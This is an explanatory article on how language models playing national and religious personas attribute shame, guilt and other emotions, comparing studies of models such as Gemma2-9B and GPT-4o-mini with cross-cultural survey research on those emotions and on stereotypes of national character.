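# How language models attribute shame, guilt and other negative emotions to national and religious groups

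## The task, the personas and the emotion reports behind the studies

Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play almost any person a user describes. When the user names a nationality or religion and asks what such a person would feel in some situation, the answer often changes with the group. Some of these changes match familiar stereotypes, such as Asian shame or Catholic guilt. Researchers have measured this mostly in models from 2023 and 2024, so their results may not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

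In one case from *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2, a small model that Meta released in September 2024, the event "Heated discussion with spouse concerning new house" and asked for an emotion and a reason. A real person had written this event on a psychologists' questionnaire more than thirty years earlier. The prompts differed only in the persona's country. For a person from China, the model's answer was shame, because the quarrel went against "Confucian values of familial unity and cooperation". For an American it was anxiety, because the argument might escalate and hurt the relationship. For an Indian it was frustration, with the added comment that heated discussions would be common in India, given what families there expect of a marriage.

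### How the prompts work

Emotion attribution is the task of naming the emotion a person would feel in a described event. A persona is an identity the model is told to adopt before it answers, such as "a person from Zambia" or "a devout Catholic". The design comes from *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024), which compared male and female personas. The studies of nationality reused its prompts almost word for word.

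A prompt consists of a persona instruction followed by a question. The instruction uses one of three wordings that Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2023 for a study of personas and reasoning. One begins "You are a person from Zambia" and requires responses that "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". Another is an instruction to adopt the identity and answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". The last gives the model a role and describes staying true to the role's characteristics as critical. The question is "What is the main emotion you would feel while experiencing this event", with the event filled in, for instance "When I had a serious argument with a dear person". The model must reply with one emotion and no explanation. Researchers often run all three wordings because small changes in a prompt can change the answers a good deal.

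This wording probably pushes the answers towards what seems typical of a country. The persona specifies only a country, with no age, job or temperament, and one of the instructions requires strict accordance with its "nature". The model therefore has to base its answer on the country, and one that gave the same answer for every nationality would arguably be failing to follow the instructions. The one-word format also leaves no room to say that Zambians, for example, differ among themselves. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to zero, so that each model always gave its most likely answer. Kamruzzaman and colleagues kept the default settings, which allow some variation.

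The nationality studies also pair events with personas regardless of country. An event's origin country is the country of the person who reported it, and the persona country is the one named in the prompt. The basic prompt includes only the persona country, so the model may have to react as a Zambian to something that happened to a student in Austria.

In a free-answer experiment, the model may name any emotion. The five models in *Angry Men, Sad Women* used 471 different emotion-related words, even after the researchers removed replies longer than one word and merged forms such as "angry" and "anger". Free answers include embarrassment, regret and disappointment, which a short list would leave out. But they are hard to score as right or wrong, because the people who reported the events were given only seven emotion words.

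A forced-choice experiment restricts the model to a fixed list of emotions. In *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) required "a single emotion out of the following", and the seven options were joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. Researchers can then compare each answer with the reported emotion, which is the one the original respondent associated with the event, and count the mismatches in a table called a confusion matrix.

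The restriction changes which differences between groups can appear. In the house example, the American persona's anxiety would have to become fear or a less similar emotion, and the Indian persona's frustration would most likely become anger. Only the Chinese persona's shame could stay the same. An answer of embarrassment would also have to change, quite possibly to shame. The list also shows the model the words "shame" and "guilt" every time, including for events where neither might otherwise have come up. Counts of "shame" from the two designs therefore do not mean the same thing.

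### Shame and guilt

Psychologists commonly distinguish shame from guilt by what the person condemns. People who feel ashamed condemn themselves as bad or worthless, often with other people's actual or possible view of them in mind, while people who feel guilty condemn something they did and may think they can still make up for it. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday feels guilt when thinking about the neglected friend and shame when thinking about having been exposed as careless.

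Matsumoto, Nezlek and Koopmann (2007), in *Evidence for Universality in Phenomenological Emotion Response System Coherence*, call shame and guilt self-conscious emotions, as do Turdubaeva and Lee. The label means that a person has to examine and judge themselves to feel either one, which is not true of an emotion like fear of a dog.

The psychologist Klaus Scherer proposed a testable distinction between shame and guilt. In his theory, an emotion depends on how someone appraises an event, including whether they expected it, who caused it, whether it broke a moral rule and how it fits their self-image. *Profiles of Emotion-antecedent Appraisal* (Scherer, 1997) set out predictions for seven emotions. Only in shame and guilt were people predicted to see themselves as the cause, and only in these two was the event predicted to fit very poorly with their self-image. Scherer predicted that people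 feeling guilt would see the act as strongly immoral, but made no such prediction for shame, since people can be ashamed of things that are nobody's fault. In the survey that tested this, respondents rated the events behind guilt and anger as more immoral than those behind the other emotions. Shame and guilt did not differ in how unpleasant the events were.

Some respondents in Scherer's survey did not accept the boundary between shame and guilt. One declined to give an event for guilt because of seeing "very little difference between shame and guilt". Others wrote under one emotion that the event was the same as for the other. These entries contained no event to show a model, so Turdubaeva and Lee had little choice but to remove them. They removed 192 entries in all, including blanks and jokes. The cleaned data therefore make the two emotions look a little more distinct than the respondents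 found them.

Many events remain borderline. A Chinese respondent reported "Failing in an exam because of laziness" under shame, which fits because other people find out about a failed exam. A reader could just as well defend guilt, because laziness is something a person does or fails to do, but a model that answers guilt is still marked wrong.

### The survey that supplied the events

Scherer's data came from the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions (ISEAR), which he directed with Harald Wallbott. Nearly all the experiments with national personas take their events from ISEAR, so its peculiarities carry over into their results.

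Scherer gives the fullest account of the method. Between 1984 and 1992, collaborators in 37 countries handed out booklets to students in class. For each of the seven emotions, in random order, the students recalled a recent situation in which they had felt it strongly. They described the situation, rated the feeling, ticked off bodily symptoms and reactions, and answered questions about the event, such as whether acquaintances would judge the behaviour in it immoral. On the last page they gave their gender, age, field of study, religion, language, country of origin, and their parents' education and occupation.

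The model experiments mostly use only the description of the situation and the emotion heading above it. They also reverse the survey's task, since the student was given the word "shame" and had to think of an event, while the model is given the event and has to recover the word. Kamruzzaman and colleagues count this as a strength, because every event was chosen to suit one of the available labels. The drawback is that a student who put an event under shame may also have been angry and frightened at the time, and the heading records only the shame.

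The descriptions vary widely in how clearly they indicate the emotion. One includes the words "I felt ashamed of her behavior", which leaves little room for a persona to affect the answer. Another reads, in full, "Getting into a crowded bus". Personas can differ most when a description gives little detail, which is also when the reported emotion is hardest to guess. Scherer cites an experiment by Reisenzein and Hofmann in which human judges read exhaustive descriptions of emotional events and picked the right emotion only 65 to 70 per cent of the time. That experiment used different material and its own set of emotions, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that no reader of ISEAR should expect to come close to 100 per cent.

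### Which people, which countries, which language

ISEAR used a convenience sample, as Scherer had almost no outside funding and relied on colleagues who volunteered. Each was to recruit about 100 students aged 18 to 35 at a university in a major city, half of them men and half psychology students. The final sample had 2,921 people with a mean age of 21.8 years, and 55 per cent were women. Numbers varied widely by country, and Wong and Bond, in *Measuring Emotionality across Cultures*, could find 20 men and 20 women in only 30 of the 37 countries. Scherer warned that city students in many places are fairly westernised, which may have reduced the chances of finding cultural differences. If so, ISEAR understates how much the wider populations differ, and a model that shows larger gaps between countries is not necessarily wrong about those populations.

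Later papers describe the survey in ways that do not agree:

- **Dates.** The University of Geneva's *Research Material and Online research* page places the collection in the 1990s, and Turdubaeva and Lee do the same. Scherer's 1984 to 1992 is the more precise account and comes from the person who ran the project. Most of the respondents would now be around sixty.
- **Countries.** Scherer and Wallbott (1994), in *Evidence for Universality and Cultural Variation of Differential Emotion Response Patterning*, give 37, as Scherer does. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) has 27, which matches an earlier stage of the project. Kamruzzaman and colleagues have 16.
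- **Language.** Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues call the events English self-reports. That is true of the file but not of what most students wrote.

Turdubaeva and Lee report that the survey covered 37 countries, but that the event texts researchers now use come from 16 of them. The file's size supports this. Seven events from each of 2,921 people would make about 20,000 texts, but the file has 7,665. That is close to 1,095 for each emotion, which suggests roughly 1,100 respondents. So the figure of about 3,000 respondents, which several of the model papers repeat, applies to the whole survey, not to the texts used in those papers.

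The 16 countries are Australia, Austria, Brazil, Bulgaria, China, Finland, Honduras, India, Malawi, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Spain, Sweden, the United States and Zambia. The survey also covered Japan and Hong Kong, but the file has no texts from either, so any claim about "Asian" shame based on this file relies on India and China. None of the 16 countries has a Muslim majority, which limits what the file can show about religion. Kamruzzaman and colleagues gave their models 110 national personas in the free-answer experiments, and for at least 94 of them the file has no texts from people of the same country to compare.

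Local collaborators translated the questionnaire into the language of their country, and a back-translation into English served as a check. After the students had filled it in, the collaborators translated the event descriptions into English and sent them to Scherer's team. Scherer found no major problems in the descriptions but conceded that the emotion words would not overlap completely between languages. The word "shame" in a Chinese student's record is therefore the researchers' English term for the Chinese word at the top of the page.

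The data include each respondent's religion, which allows comparisons between religious groups as well as countries. Scherer mentions in passing that the background variables, including religion, "had little effect on most of the variables in the study", and so reports no figures for them. Without the figures, this is only a hint that religion may matter less to these students' accounts of emotion than people commonly believe.

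### Stereotypes and representational harm

A stereotype is a generalisation about a social group, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues point out that it can be positive, neutral or negative. Representational harm is the harm of depicting a group in a reductive or stereotyped way, which hides the differences among its members. It can occur even if no one loses a job or is refused a loan as a result.

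Kamruzzaman and colleagues see a risk of this in the Indian answer about the house, which treats heated quarrels as a normal part of Indian marriages. The Chinese answer is harder to judge. Some Chinese spouses might well feel ashamed after such an argument, but ISEAR does not show how many, because it records only one person's label for each event and so cannot be used to compare how two nationalities react to the same event.

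## What surveys of people show about shame and guilt across countries and religions

*The Chrysanthemum and the Sword*, a 1946 book about Japan by the American anthropologist Ruth Benedict, did much to popularize the belief that some peoples live by shame and others by guilt. Psychologists have since surveyed people in dozens of countries about both emotions. They find differences between countries, but most are small compared with the differences among people of the same country, and only some go in the direction Benedict would have expected.

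### Shame cultures and guilt cultures

Benedict studied Japan for the United States government during the Second World War. She could not travel there, so she relied on interviews with Japanese Americans and on books, films and translated documents. She distinguished guilt cultures from shame cultures by what keeps people from behaving badly. In a guilt culture, children learn absolute moral standards and develop a conscience, which troubles them even when nobody knows what they did. In a shame culture, people behave well mainly to avoid criticism or ridicule. First Things' *Shame and Guilt* quotes her statement that shame "requires an audience or at least a man's fantasy of an audience". Benedict also thought that confession can relieve guilt, but that making a fault public does not relieve shame.

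According to *Ruth Benedict's Legacy of Shame*, the book has sold more than 1.4 million copies in Japan, where writers on Japanese identity came to treat it as a founding text. So a Japanese student who tells a psychologist that the Japanese are prone to shame may be repeating an idea that Benedict made popular.

Benedict's clause about a fantasy of an audience is a problem because someone who blushes alone at the thought of being seen has already internalized the standard that others would apply, and shame of that kind works much like a conscience. The classicist Douglas Cairns raised this objection in writing about ancient Greece, another supposed shame culture. Gerhart Piers, a psychoanalyst, and Milton Singer, an anthropologist, argued in 1953 that whole cultures could not be sorted by shame and guilt, since both emotions occur very widely. The anthropologist George De Vos found plenty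 of guilt in Japan itself, especially towards parents whose sacrifices a child had failed to repay. Historians criticized Benedict for treating Japan as unchanging.

In 1990 Millie Creighton, also an anthropologist, reviewed four decades of this argument and partly defended Benedict. Creighton read Benedict as saying that Japan and the United States rely on shame and guilt to different degrees, not that Japanese people lack guilt or Americans lack shame. Creighton tied guilt to breaking a rule and the fear of punishment, and shame to falling short of an ideal and the fear of abandonment. A society in which belonging to a group matters a great deal would then have good reason to raise its children through shame. This version is easier to defend. It also suggests that people in group-minded societies report more shame, or stronger shame, than people elsewhere, which surveys can test.

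### What the ISEAR students reported

Psychologists usually put that prediction in terms of individualism and collectivism. Individualist cultures encourage people to look after themselves and their immediate families, while collectivist ones encourage them to belong to groups that look after them in exchange for loyalty. The Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede used surveys of people's work values to score countries on this dimension and several others.

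ISEAR offers the broadest test, because the students in all 37 countries rated their own shame and guilt as well as describing the events. In *Evidence for universality and cultural variation of differential emotion response patterning*, Scherer and Wallbott found that the seven emotions differed strongly in what people felt, how their bodies reacted and what they did. These profiles varied much less from country to country. Matsumoto and colleagues cite effect sizes of .16 to .24 for the differences between countries, which, when squared, means that country accounts for about 3 to 6 per cent of the variation.

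Wallbott and Scherer returned to shame and guilt in 1995 and did find a contrast that follows collectivism. In individualist countries, people described shame and guilt in fairly similar ways. In collectivist countries the two differed more. Shame passed more quickly than guilt, and people were less inclined to regard what they had done as immoral. These findings don't support the simple form of the stereotype, in which shame is more crushing in collectivist countries.

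In 2007, Matsumoto and colleagues reanalysed the survey to separate differences between countries from differences among people within the same country. The ratings covered how intense the emotion was, how hard the person tried to control it, what they said and did, and which bodily symptoms they noticed. For every rating and every emotion, over 90 per cent of the variation was among people of the same country, and in most cases over 95 per cent.

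A person's nationality reveals little about how intensely they feel shame if only a small share of the variation lies between countries. Suppose that share is 5 per cent and ratings follow a bell curve. One person is chosen at random from a country one standard deviation above the average country, and another from a country one standard deviation below it. The person from the higher country will give the higher rating about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 if nationality made no difference.

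In the same analysis, students from collectivist countries did not report more intense shame and guilt than other students. Matsumoto and colleagues had expected that they would, as some earlier research had suggested. Long-term orientation, another of Hofstede's dimensions, mattered more. It is the degree to which a culture encourages people to put off gratification. In countries that score high on it, students showed shame and guilt less in their faces, voices and gestures, but they also reported making less effort to control these feelings. East Asian countries tend to score high, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that East Asians struggle to hide an unusually strong sense of shame.

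These null results are not conclusive, partly because 36 countries is a small sample for comparing countries. By the paper's rough estimate for a related test, a sample of that size gives only a 41 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .3. The variation among individuals also includes considerable noise, because each student recalled a different event and rated it on a scale of only four points. Country could therefore account for more than 5 per cent of the variation in people's usual level of shame.

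A bigger limitation is that the questionnaire asked every student for one event of each emotion. ISEAR can therefore show whether Indian students described their shame as more intense than Swedish students did, but not whether they felt ashamed more often, which is probably what most people mean when they call a nation prone to shame.

### Whether the words mean the same thing

All such comparisons assume that "shame" and its translations name roughly the same feeling. *Cultural differences in the meaning of guilt and shame* gives some support for this. Across the cultures and languages in that study, guilt involved concern for others and a wish to put things right, and shame involved feeling exposed and wanting to withdraw. The cultural differences were small and unrelated to collectivism. They were associated with power distance (how far a culture encourages less powerful people to accept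 inequality) and, less strongly, with uncertainty avoidance (how threatening people find the unknown).

Mandarin fits the English categories of shame and guilt less well. Earlier research had identified seven Mandarin terms for experiences that English speakers would call shame or guilt. *Understanding Shame and Guilt in Chinese Culture* reports three studies in which Mandarin speakers recalled such experiences, including what they had thought and wanted to do at the time. Based on their answers, the terms fell into three clusters. Translating a Chinese survey into English therefore means fitting three clusters into two words, and the translator's choices partly determine how much shame appears in the results.

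The English word "shame" can also be unclear. When Boiger, Mesquita and colleagues (2013) piloted a questionnaire about shame for *Condoned or Condemned*, their American participants had difficulty understanding the word. The final version explained that shame included feeling humbled, inadequate or embarrassed, and repeated the explanation for the Americans. Some of the material came from interviews that used the Japanese word *hazukashii*, which people also use for ordinary embarrassment. A difference between survey results for "shame" and for *hazukashii* could therefore come from the words' different meanings.

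Daniel Sznycer and colleagues got around part of this problem in 2018 by comparing patterns instead of levels. They asked 899 people in 15 small-scale societies about a set of misdeeds and failings. Some participants said how ashamed they would feel in each case, and others said how badly they would think of someone in that position. In society after society, the things people found most shameful were largely those that most lowered a person in others' eyes. The pattern also held to a considerable extent between societies that had no contact with each other. This is good evidence that shame has a common function. But it doesn't show whether some societies feel more shame than others, because two societies can agree on which things are most shameful while one feels more shame about all of them.

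### Anger and shame in the United States and Japan

Psychologists have compared the United States and Japan, the pair Benedict had in mind, more closely than most other countries. Boiger and colleagues drew on a diary study in which 53 American and 50 Japanese students noted their latest emotion four times a day for a week. Among emotions that arose between people, the researchers found 66 reports of anger (31 American and 35 Japanese) but only 15 of shame or embarrassment (nine American and six Japanese). Fifteen reports are too few to show that the countries are alike, and Boiger and colleagues cite other research in which Japanese students reported more shame and less anger than Americans. Still, shame seems to have been uncommon in an ordinary week in both places.

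The team wrote short scenes based on the diaries and a set of interviews, half from each country. They changed the characters' names to suit the reader, so an American might read about a "Lauren" whose story came from Japan. In the first main experiment, 86 American and 77 Japanese students rated either 40 scenes of anger or 40 of shame. They judged how likely each scene was to happen to most students they knew, and how likely it was to make those students angry or ashamed.

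The idea was that everyday life in a culture produces more of the situations that lead to emotions the culture approves of. The results for anger fit this fairly well. On a seven-point scale, for each extra point of anger, American students rated a situation .22 of a point more likely and Japanese students rated it .09 less likely. For shame the directions reversed as predicted, with ratings .05 lower among Americans and .04 higher among Japanese. Both of these slopes were tiny and neither was statistically significant, although the difference between the two countries just was. The slopes for shame were somewhat larger when students judged scenes from their own country, with ratings .09 lower among Americans and .07 higher among Japanese.

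Differences in shame were clearer when the researchers asked what people are ashamed of. Another 160 students sorted the same scenes into piles by similarity, and the researchers used a statistical procedure to turn the piles into a map of how similar the scenes seemed. The American and Japanese maps were almost the same. One dimension of the shame scenes ran from lasting personal flaws, such as being a bad son who has not called home for weeks, to passing losses of face, such as being overheard talking to oneself by a stranger. Another ran from shame caused by other people to shame the person had caused.

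The two groups differed in which scenes they found most shameful. Americans gave higher shame ratings to scenes that exposed a personal flaw and to scenes that someone else had caused. Japanese students gave higher ratings to public losses of face and to scenes for which the person was responsible. Both differences were statistically significant, while the corresponding differences for anger were not.

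These results only partly fit Benedict's scheme. Public face mattered more to the Japanese students, as she would have predicted. But the Americans felt more shame than the Japanese when other people caused it, even though her scheme treats American culture as one in which people judge themselves. Knowing a country's overall level of shame would not help much in predicting these answers, since the same event can rank high in one country and low in the other.

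### How people value shame

Most scholars now agree that emotion has several facets, such as how people respond to events and how they want to feel, and that cultures are similar in some ways and different in others on each facet (Tsai, 2013, *The Cultural Shaping of Emotion*). Ying Wong and Jeanne Tsai applied the distinction between these two facets to shame in "Cultural Models of Shame and Guilt", their 2007 chapter in the handbook *The Self-Conscious Emotions*.

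Their argument starts from cultural differences in how people see the self. People in the United States tend to see the self as separate from others and made up of stable inner traits, and they place great weight on thinking well of themselves. Shame is a serious threat to them because it condemns the whole self, and Western psychologists came to treat guilt as the healthier emotion. In cultures where people see themselves mainly through their relationships, noticing how one looks to others is part of behaving well. Shame there hurts but prompts people to improve, and the distinction between shame and guilt matters less.

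If Wong and Tsai are right, the same amount of shame should have different effects in different places. A 2003 study of salespeople by Richard Bagozzi and colleagues fits this prediction. Dutch salespeople who felt ashamed in front of a customer tended to withdraw and protect themselves, while Filipino salespeople put more effort into their relations with customers and colleagues. In *Humiliated fury is not universal*, Kirchner, Boiger and colleagues examined the common belief that people turn intense shame into anger because they cannot bear it. Their two studies in the United States and Japan led them to reject it as a general rule.

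Child-rearing practices fit the same pattern. Boiger and colleagues describe *hansei*, a time at the end of the Japanese school day when pupils reflect on what they could do better, and contrast it with the praise that American parents and teachers use to shield children from shame. They also cite research in which Japanese participants rated shame as unpleasant, though less so than Americans did. This evidence suggests that Japanese people have more uses for shame than Americans do, not that they enjoy it or seek it out.

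The psychologists Usha Menon and Richard Shweder found a sharper contrast between Americans and people in a Hindu temple town in the Indian state of Orissa. They asked both groups which of shame, happiness and anger was most different from the other two. Americans tended to pick happiness, because the other two feel bad. The people in Orissa tended to pick anger, because it breaks up social life, while happiness and *lajja*, the local word closest to shame, help hold it together. *Lajja* also covers modesty and proper reserve, so some of the contrast again comes from translation.

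Michael Eid and Ed Diener gathered more systematic evidence on emotion norms, meaning people's views of which emotions are desirable and appropriate. In a study published in 2001, 1,846 students in four countries rated four pleasant emotions (joy, affection, pride and contentment) and four unpleasant ones (anger, fear, sadness and guilt), but not shame. Eid and Diener then sorted the students into groups with similar patterns of answers to see how far people within each country agreed.

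| Share of students in groups that regard | Australia | United States | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four pleasant emotions as desirable | 83% | 83% | 32% | 9% |
| guilt as clearly undesirable | 62% | 57% | 47% | 14% |
| all four unpleasant emotions as desirable | 24% | 22% | 21% | 22% |

The differences in the first two rows are very large by the standards of this field. Much of the gap over pleasant emotions comes from pride, which about a third of the Chinese students considered undesirable, though they tended to approve of joy and affection. The row for guilt does not fit the old labels, because the students who rejected guilt came most often from Australia and the United States, which Benedict's readers would call guilt cultures. Yet in every group, the American students reported slightly more frequent guilt than the Chinese students. A country's norms about guilt are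 therefore a poor guide to how often its people feel it. Within each country, the link between a person's norms and their reported emotions was weak to moderate.

Eid and Diener also found more disagreement within China than within the other countries. At most about a third of the Chinese students shared any one view of the pleasant emotions, while five out of six Americans shared a single view. Vishkin, Kitayama and colleagues (2022), in *Adherence to Emotion Norms Is Greater in Individualist Cultures*, pointed out that this study covered only four countries and eight emotions, and that its results for unpleasant emotions were unclear. They studied more than 200,000 people in 69 countries and found the same tendency. In more individualist countries, people's emotions were more alike and closer to the national average.

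This contradicts the usual assumption that collectivist societies produce more uniform people. Vishkin and colleagues accept that such societies enforce stricter rules for behaviour, but argue that individualist cultures value inner states more and so put more pressure on people to have the right ones. On this evidence, a single answer for what "a Chinese person" feels would leave out more people than a single answer for an Australian, although the study covers emotions in general and does not establish whether this holds for shame.

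### Religious teaching and what believers report

Claims about religion and guilt often rest on doctrine. Rabbi Sacks argues in *Guilt Cultures* that guilt belongs to a morality of conscience that separates the sinner from the sin, so remorse, confession and restitution can remove it, while shame leaves a stain on the person. In *Guilt, Shame and Embarrassment*, Ho, Fu and Ng draw a similar contrast between Christian teaching about sin and Chinese thought, but regard both emotions as universal. Catholicism's reputation for guilt also has reasons specific to it, including regular confession to a priest and the examination of conscience beforehand.

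Doctrine alone doesn't establish how guilty believers feel. Frequent confession might make people dwell on their sins, or it might relieve them of guilt that a Protestant would continue to feel.

The sociologists Stephen Vaisey and Christian Smith tested the stereotype of Catholic guilt in 2008 with a national survey that asked American teenagers how often they felt guilty. Catholic teenagers did not report more guilt than others, and devout Catholics did not report more than lax ones. This is the most direct test of the stereotype, and it has the advantage of comparing religions within one country. But it covers only one generation of American Catholics. People who talk about Catholic guilt often have in mind an older and stricter upbringing, and a survey of teenagers in the 2000s provides little evidence about that.

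Some evidence does partly support the stereotype of Catholic guilt. In 2006 the psychologist Kennon Sheldon compared people's motives for practising their religion, and Catholics scored higher than Protestants on doing so out of guilt or a feeling that they ought to. This finding is narrower than the stereotype, because a person can go to Mass to avoid feeling guilty about missing it and feel no guiltier than anyone else about the rest of life.

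In 2001, Adam Cohen and Paul Rozin compared how Jews and Protestants morally judge people with bad thoughts, such as a man who considers having an affair. Protestants judged him more harshly for the thought than Jews did, and they were more likely to believe that people can control such thoughts and will act on them. The two groups differed much less in how they judged actions. The experiment did not measure whether Protestants feel more guilt, though one might expect them to, since believers who count thoughts as sins have more occasions for it. Popular culture in the United States attributes special guilt to Jews and Catholics rather than Protestants.

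There is much less evidence on shame and guilt among Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists than among Christians, and it usually comes from different countries. Menon and Shweder's participants were Hindus, but they also spoke Oriya and lived in one temple town, and any of these could explain how they regarded *lajja*. Similarly, if a survey finds a difference between Buddhists in Thailand and Catholics in Poland, either religion or country could explain it. Comparing several religions within one country would avoid this problem.

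### Whether beliefs about national character are accurate

Stereotypes of shame and guilt are among the beliefs people hold about what the people of a country are like. Antonio Terracciano and colleagues tested such beliefs in a 2005 study in *Science*. They asked 3,989 people in 49 cultures to rate the typical member of their own culture on thirty personality traits. Then they compared these ratings with the average scores of real people, who had either rated themselves or been rated by someone who knew them.

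People within a culture agreed fairly well about their national character, but their descriptions did not match the culture's average personality scores. Americans, for example, described the typical American as assertive, and Canadians described the typical Canadian as submissive, although the two nations had nearly the same scores for assertiveness. Terracciano and colleagues concluded that these beliefs are unfounded stereotypes, which may help people maintain a national identity. One of the thirty traits, self-consciousness, is close to the subject of this section because shame and embarrassment are at the core of the questionnaire's definition of it.

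Critics objected to using average personality ratings to compare countries. When people rate themselves as punctual or easily embarrassed, they probably compare themselves with those around them. In a country where almost everyone is punctual, a punctual person may give an average rating, and the national average will then hide a real difference. Ratings by acquaintances have the same problem, because acquaintances usually live in the same country. Steven Heine, Emma Buchtel and Ara Norenzayan made this argument about conscientiousness in 2008. They compared both kinds of rating, as well as beliefs about national character, with outside signs of the trait, such as the accuracy of public clocks and the speed of postal clerks. The beliefs matched these signs better than people's ratings of themselves did.

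In 2013, Robert McCrae, Terracciano and colleagues replied by defending the measured averages and reporting new descriptions from 26 cultures, which again were only weakly related to those averages. The dispute remains partly open for conscientiousness. It is harder to settle for shame, because shame has no outward measure comparable to the accuracy of public clocks, and researchers rely almost entirely on what people report about themselves and each other.

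Those reports may already contain some stereotype. In *Emotions Across Cultures and Methods*, Scollon, Diener and colleagues measured the emotions of 416 European American, Asian American, Hispanic, Japanese and Indian students. The students described their emotions in general, recorded them as they happened for one week, and later recalled that week's emotions. In all five groups, the general descriptions helped to predict what students remembered, even after the researchers controlled for what the students had recorded at the time. People seem to fill in their memories with their idea of what they are usually like. ISEAR relied on memory throughout, so a student who believed that people like her feel a lot of shame may have remembered an event as more shameful than it was.

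## Free-answer experiments with national personas

Surveys of people find mostly small differences between countries in shame and guilt. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman and colleagues examined how four language models' answers change when each model plays people from 110 countries. The models named different emotions for different parts of the world, including more shame for Asia and more fear for Africa. The size of these differences is much less clear. The result for Asia also comes from a group with about twice as many Muslim-majority countries as East Asian ones.

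### How the experiment worked

The models were Gemma2-9B from Google, Llama3.2-3B from Meta, Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral AI, and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI. All four versions date from 2024. The first three were small even then, with about 9, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). GPT-4o-mini was OpenAI's cheaper option.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues selected 22 countries from each of the United Nations' five regional groups. They chose at random in four groups and meant to include all of Eastern Europe, which they thought had 22 members. It has 23 according to the United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States*, and they left out Albania. Each persona responded to all 7,665 ISEAR events under each of the three persona instructions, which makes 505,890 prompts per region for each model and about ten million in total.

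Every persona received the same events, so any difference in the answers, such as a higher shame score for one region, must come from the name of the country or from random variation. For the event "After a big fight with my parents", for example, Gemma answered anger for an American and sadness for a Zambian.

The models did not always reply with one emotion, as instructed. Some replies had several words, some were refusals, and a few were not words, such as "xyklam". Kamruzzaman and colleagues dropped every reply longer than one word, which left 732,437 answers. If that figure refers to one run through the 843,150 combinations of event and country, they lost about 13 per cent. They don't report whether the losses were even across countries. If a model wrote "deep shame" more often for one country than for another, the filter would have removed more shame answers from that country's count.

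### Regional patterns

Overall, the models attributed more shame to Asia-Pacific personas and more fear, joy and disappointment to African ones. They attributed more embarrassment and regret to the Western European group, which also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and more frustration and disgust to Eastern European personas. Only some of these patterns appeared in all four models. The table shows the emotions that Kamruzzaman and colleagues highlight for each model.

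| Model | Asia-Pacific | Africa | Eastern Europe | Latin America | Western Europe and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | shame, sadness | fear, joy, disappointment | | | |
| Llama3.2-3B | | fear, disappointment | | frustration | embarrassment |
| Mistral-7B | | fear, disappointment | pride, frustration | sorrow | |
| GPT-4o-mini | shame, sadness | fear, joy | | | embarrassment, guilt, anxiety |

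Fear attributed to African personas is the only pattern in all four rows. Shame attributed to Asia-Pacific personas, the result closest to a familiar stereotype, appears in two. Mistral attributed more frustration to Eastern European personas, while Llama attributed more to Latin American ones. The results therefore don't show one set of national stereotypes shared by all the models.

Some of the differences may be in vocabulary more than in emotion. Sorrow and sadness are near-synonyms, and people often use "embarrassment" for a milder form of shame. Suppose a model answers "shame" for a Korean and "embarrassment" for a Dane after the same clumsy remark at a party. Both answers describe someone who feels exposed in front of others, but the word for the Korean is harsher. That could still be a stereotype, but a different one from the belief that Koreans feel exposed in situations that leave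 Danes indifferent. Adding the counts for shame and embarrassment together would help to distinguish these two stereotypes, but the paper counts each word separately.

In another experiment with the seven ISEAR emotions, Kamruzzaman and colleagues added a gender to each nationality. The models attributed more anger and shame to men and more sadness and fear to women, while joy hardly differed by gender. They again attributed more shame to Asia-Pacific personas than to others.

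### Comparison with Hofstede's scores

Kamruzzaman and colleagues also compared the answers for ten countries, two from each region, with Hofstede's scores for national cultures. Gemma's answers matched the scores most closely. It gave more shame and fear to countries with high power distance, such as Russia, China and India, and more joy and relief to the United States and Norway. GPT-4o-mini showed a weaker version of the same pattern, while Mistral gave the hierarchical countries more embarrassment and surprise instead of shame. Llama gave less anxiety to Russia and Slovenia, although Hofstede's theory would predict more, because both countries score high on uncertainty avoidance, meaning that people there find the unknown threatening.

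Ten countries are too few to tell whether the models have absorbed something like Hofstede's theory. On power distance, the United States scores 40 and Norway 31, while the other eight countries score between 60 and 93. The comparison is therefore mostly between two Western countries and the other eight, and individualism would explain the results about as well as hierarchy. The paper describes the links without giving correlation coefficients. With ten countries, a correlation has to reach about .63 to be statistically significant.

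### The reasons the models gave

To find out how the models justified their answers, Kamruzzaman and colleagues selected 2,000 examples from 20 countries and asked them for an emotion and a short explanation. They read some of the explanations and then used topic-modelling software, which groups texts with similar wording and lists typical words for each group.

The researchers read the models' explanations and concluded that they follow the textbook contrast between collectivism and individualism. For China, India, Cuba and Malawi, the models wrote about harmony, family expectations and dishonour to the group. For the United States and Britain, they wrote about personal freedom, rights and individual well-being.

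For the event "When employer made a pass at me whilst I was at work", Gemma answered "anger" with a Slovenian persona and called the behaviour unacceptable. With a Chinese persona, it answered "shame", because the incident "would be embarrassing and bring dishonor to myself and my family". This difference could matter because the first answer blames the employer, while the second places the disgrace on the employee.

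Other published examples do not fit the contrast. In one event, close relatives tried to talk someone out of studying psychology because of its low status. GPT-4o-mini answered pride for the Indian, who had gone ahead anyway, and respect for the Swede, who saw love and concern in the relatives' advice. If the model had followed a collectivist stereotype, the Indian would have deferred to the family and the Swede would have resented the interference. Mistral answered thankfulness for a Somali after a breakup with a first girlfriend, which is hard to connect with any common belief about Somalia. Kamruzzaman and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples can't show how often the models relied on a stereotype.

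The topic counts in the paper's appendix are more systematic and cover the ten largest topics for each of six countries. The last column of the table below gives the total for topics whose key words include the persona's own country or nationality.

| Persona country | Explanations in the ten largest topics | Of these, in topics that name the country or nationality |
|---|---|---|
| China | 133 | 92 (69%) |
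| Russia | 136 | 81 (60%) |
| Cuba | 141 | 77 (55%) |
| Malawi | 90 | 43 (48%) |
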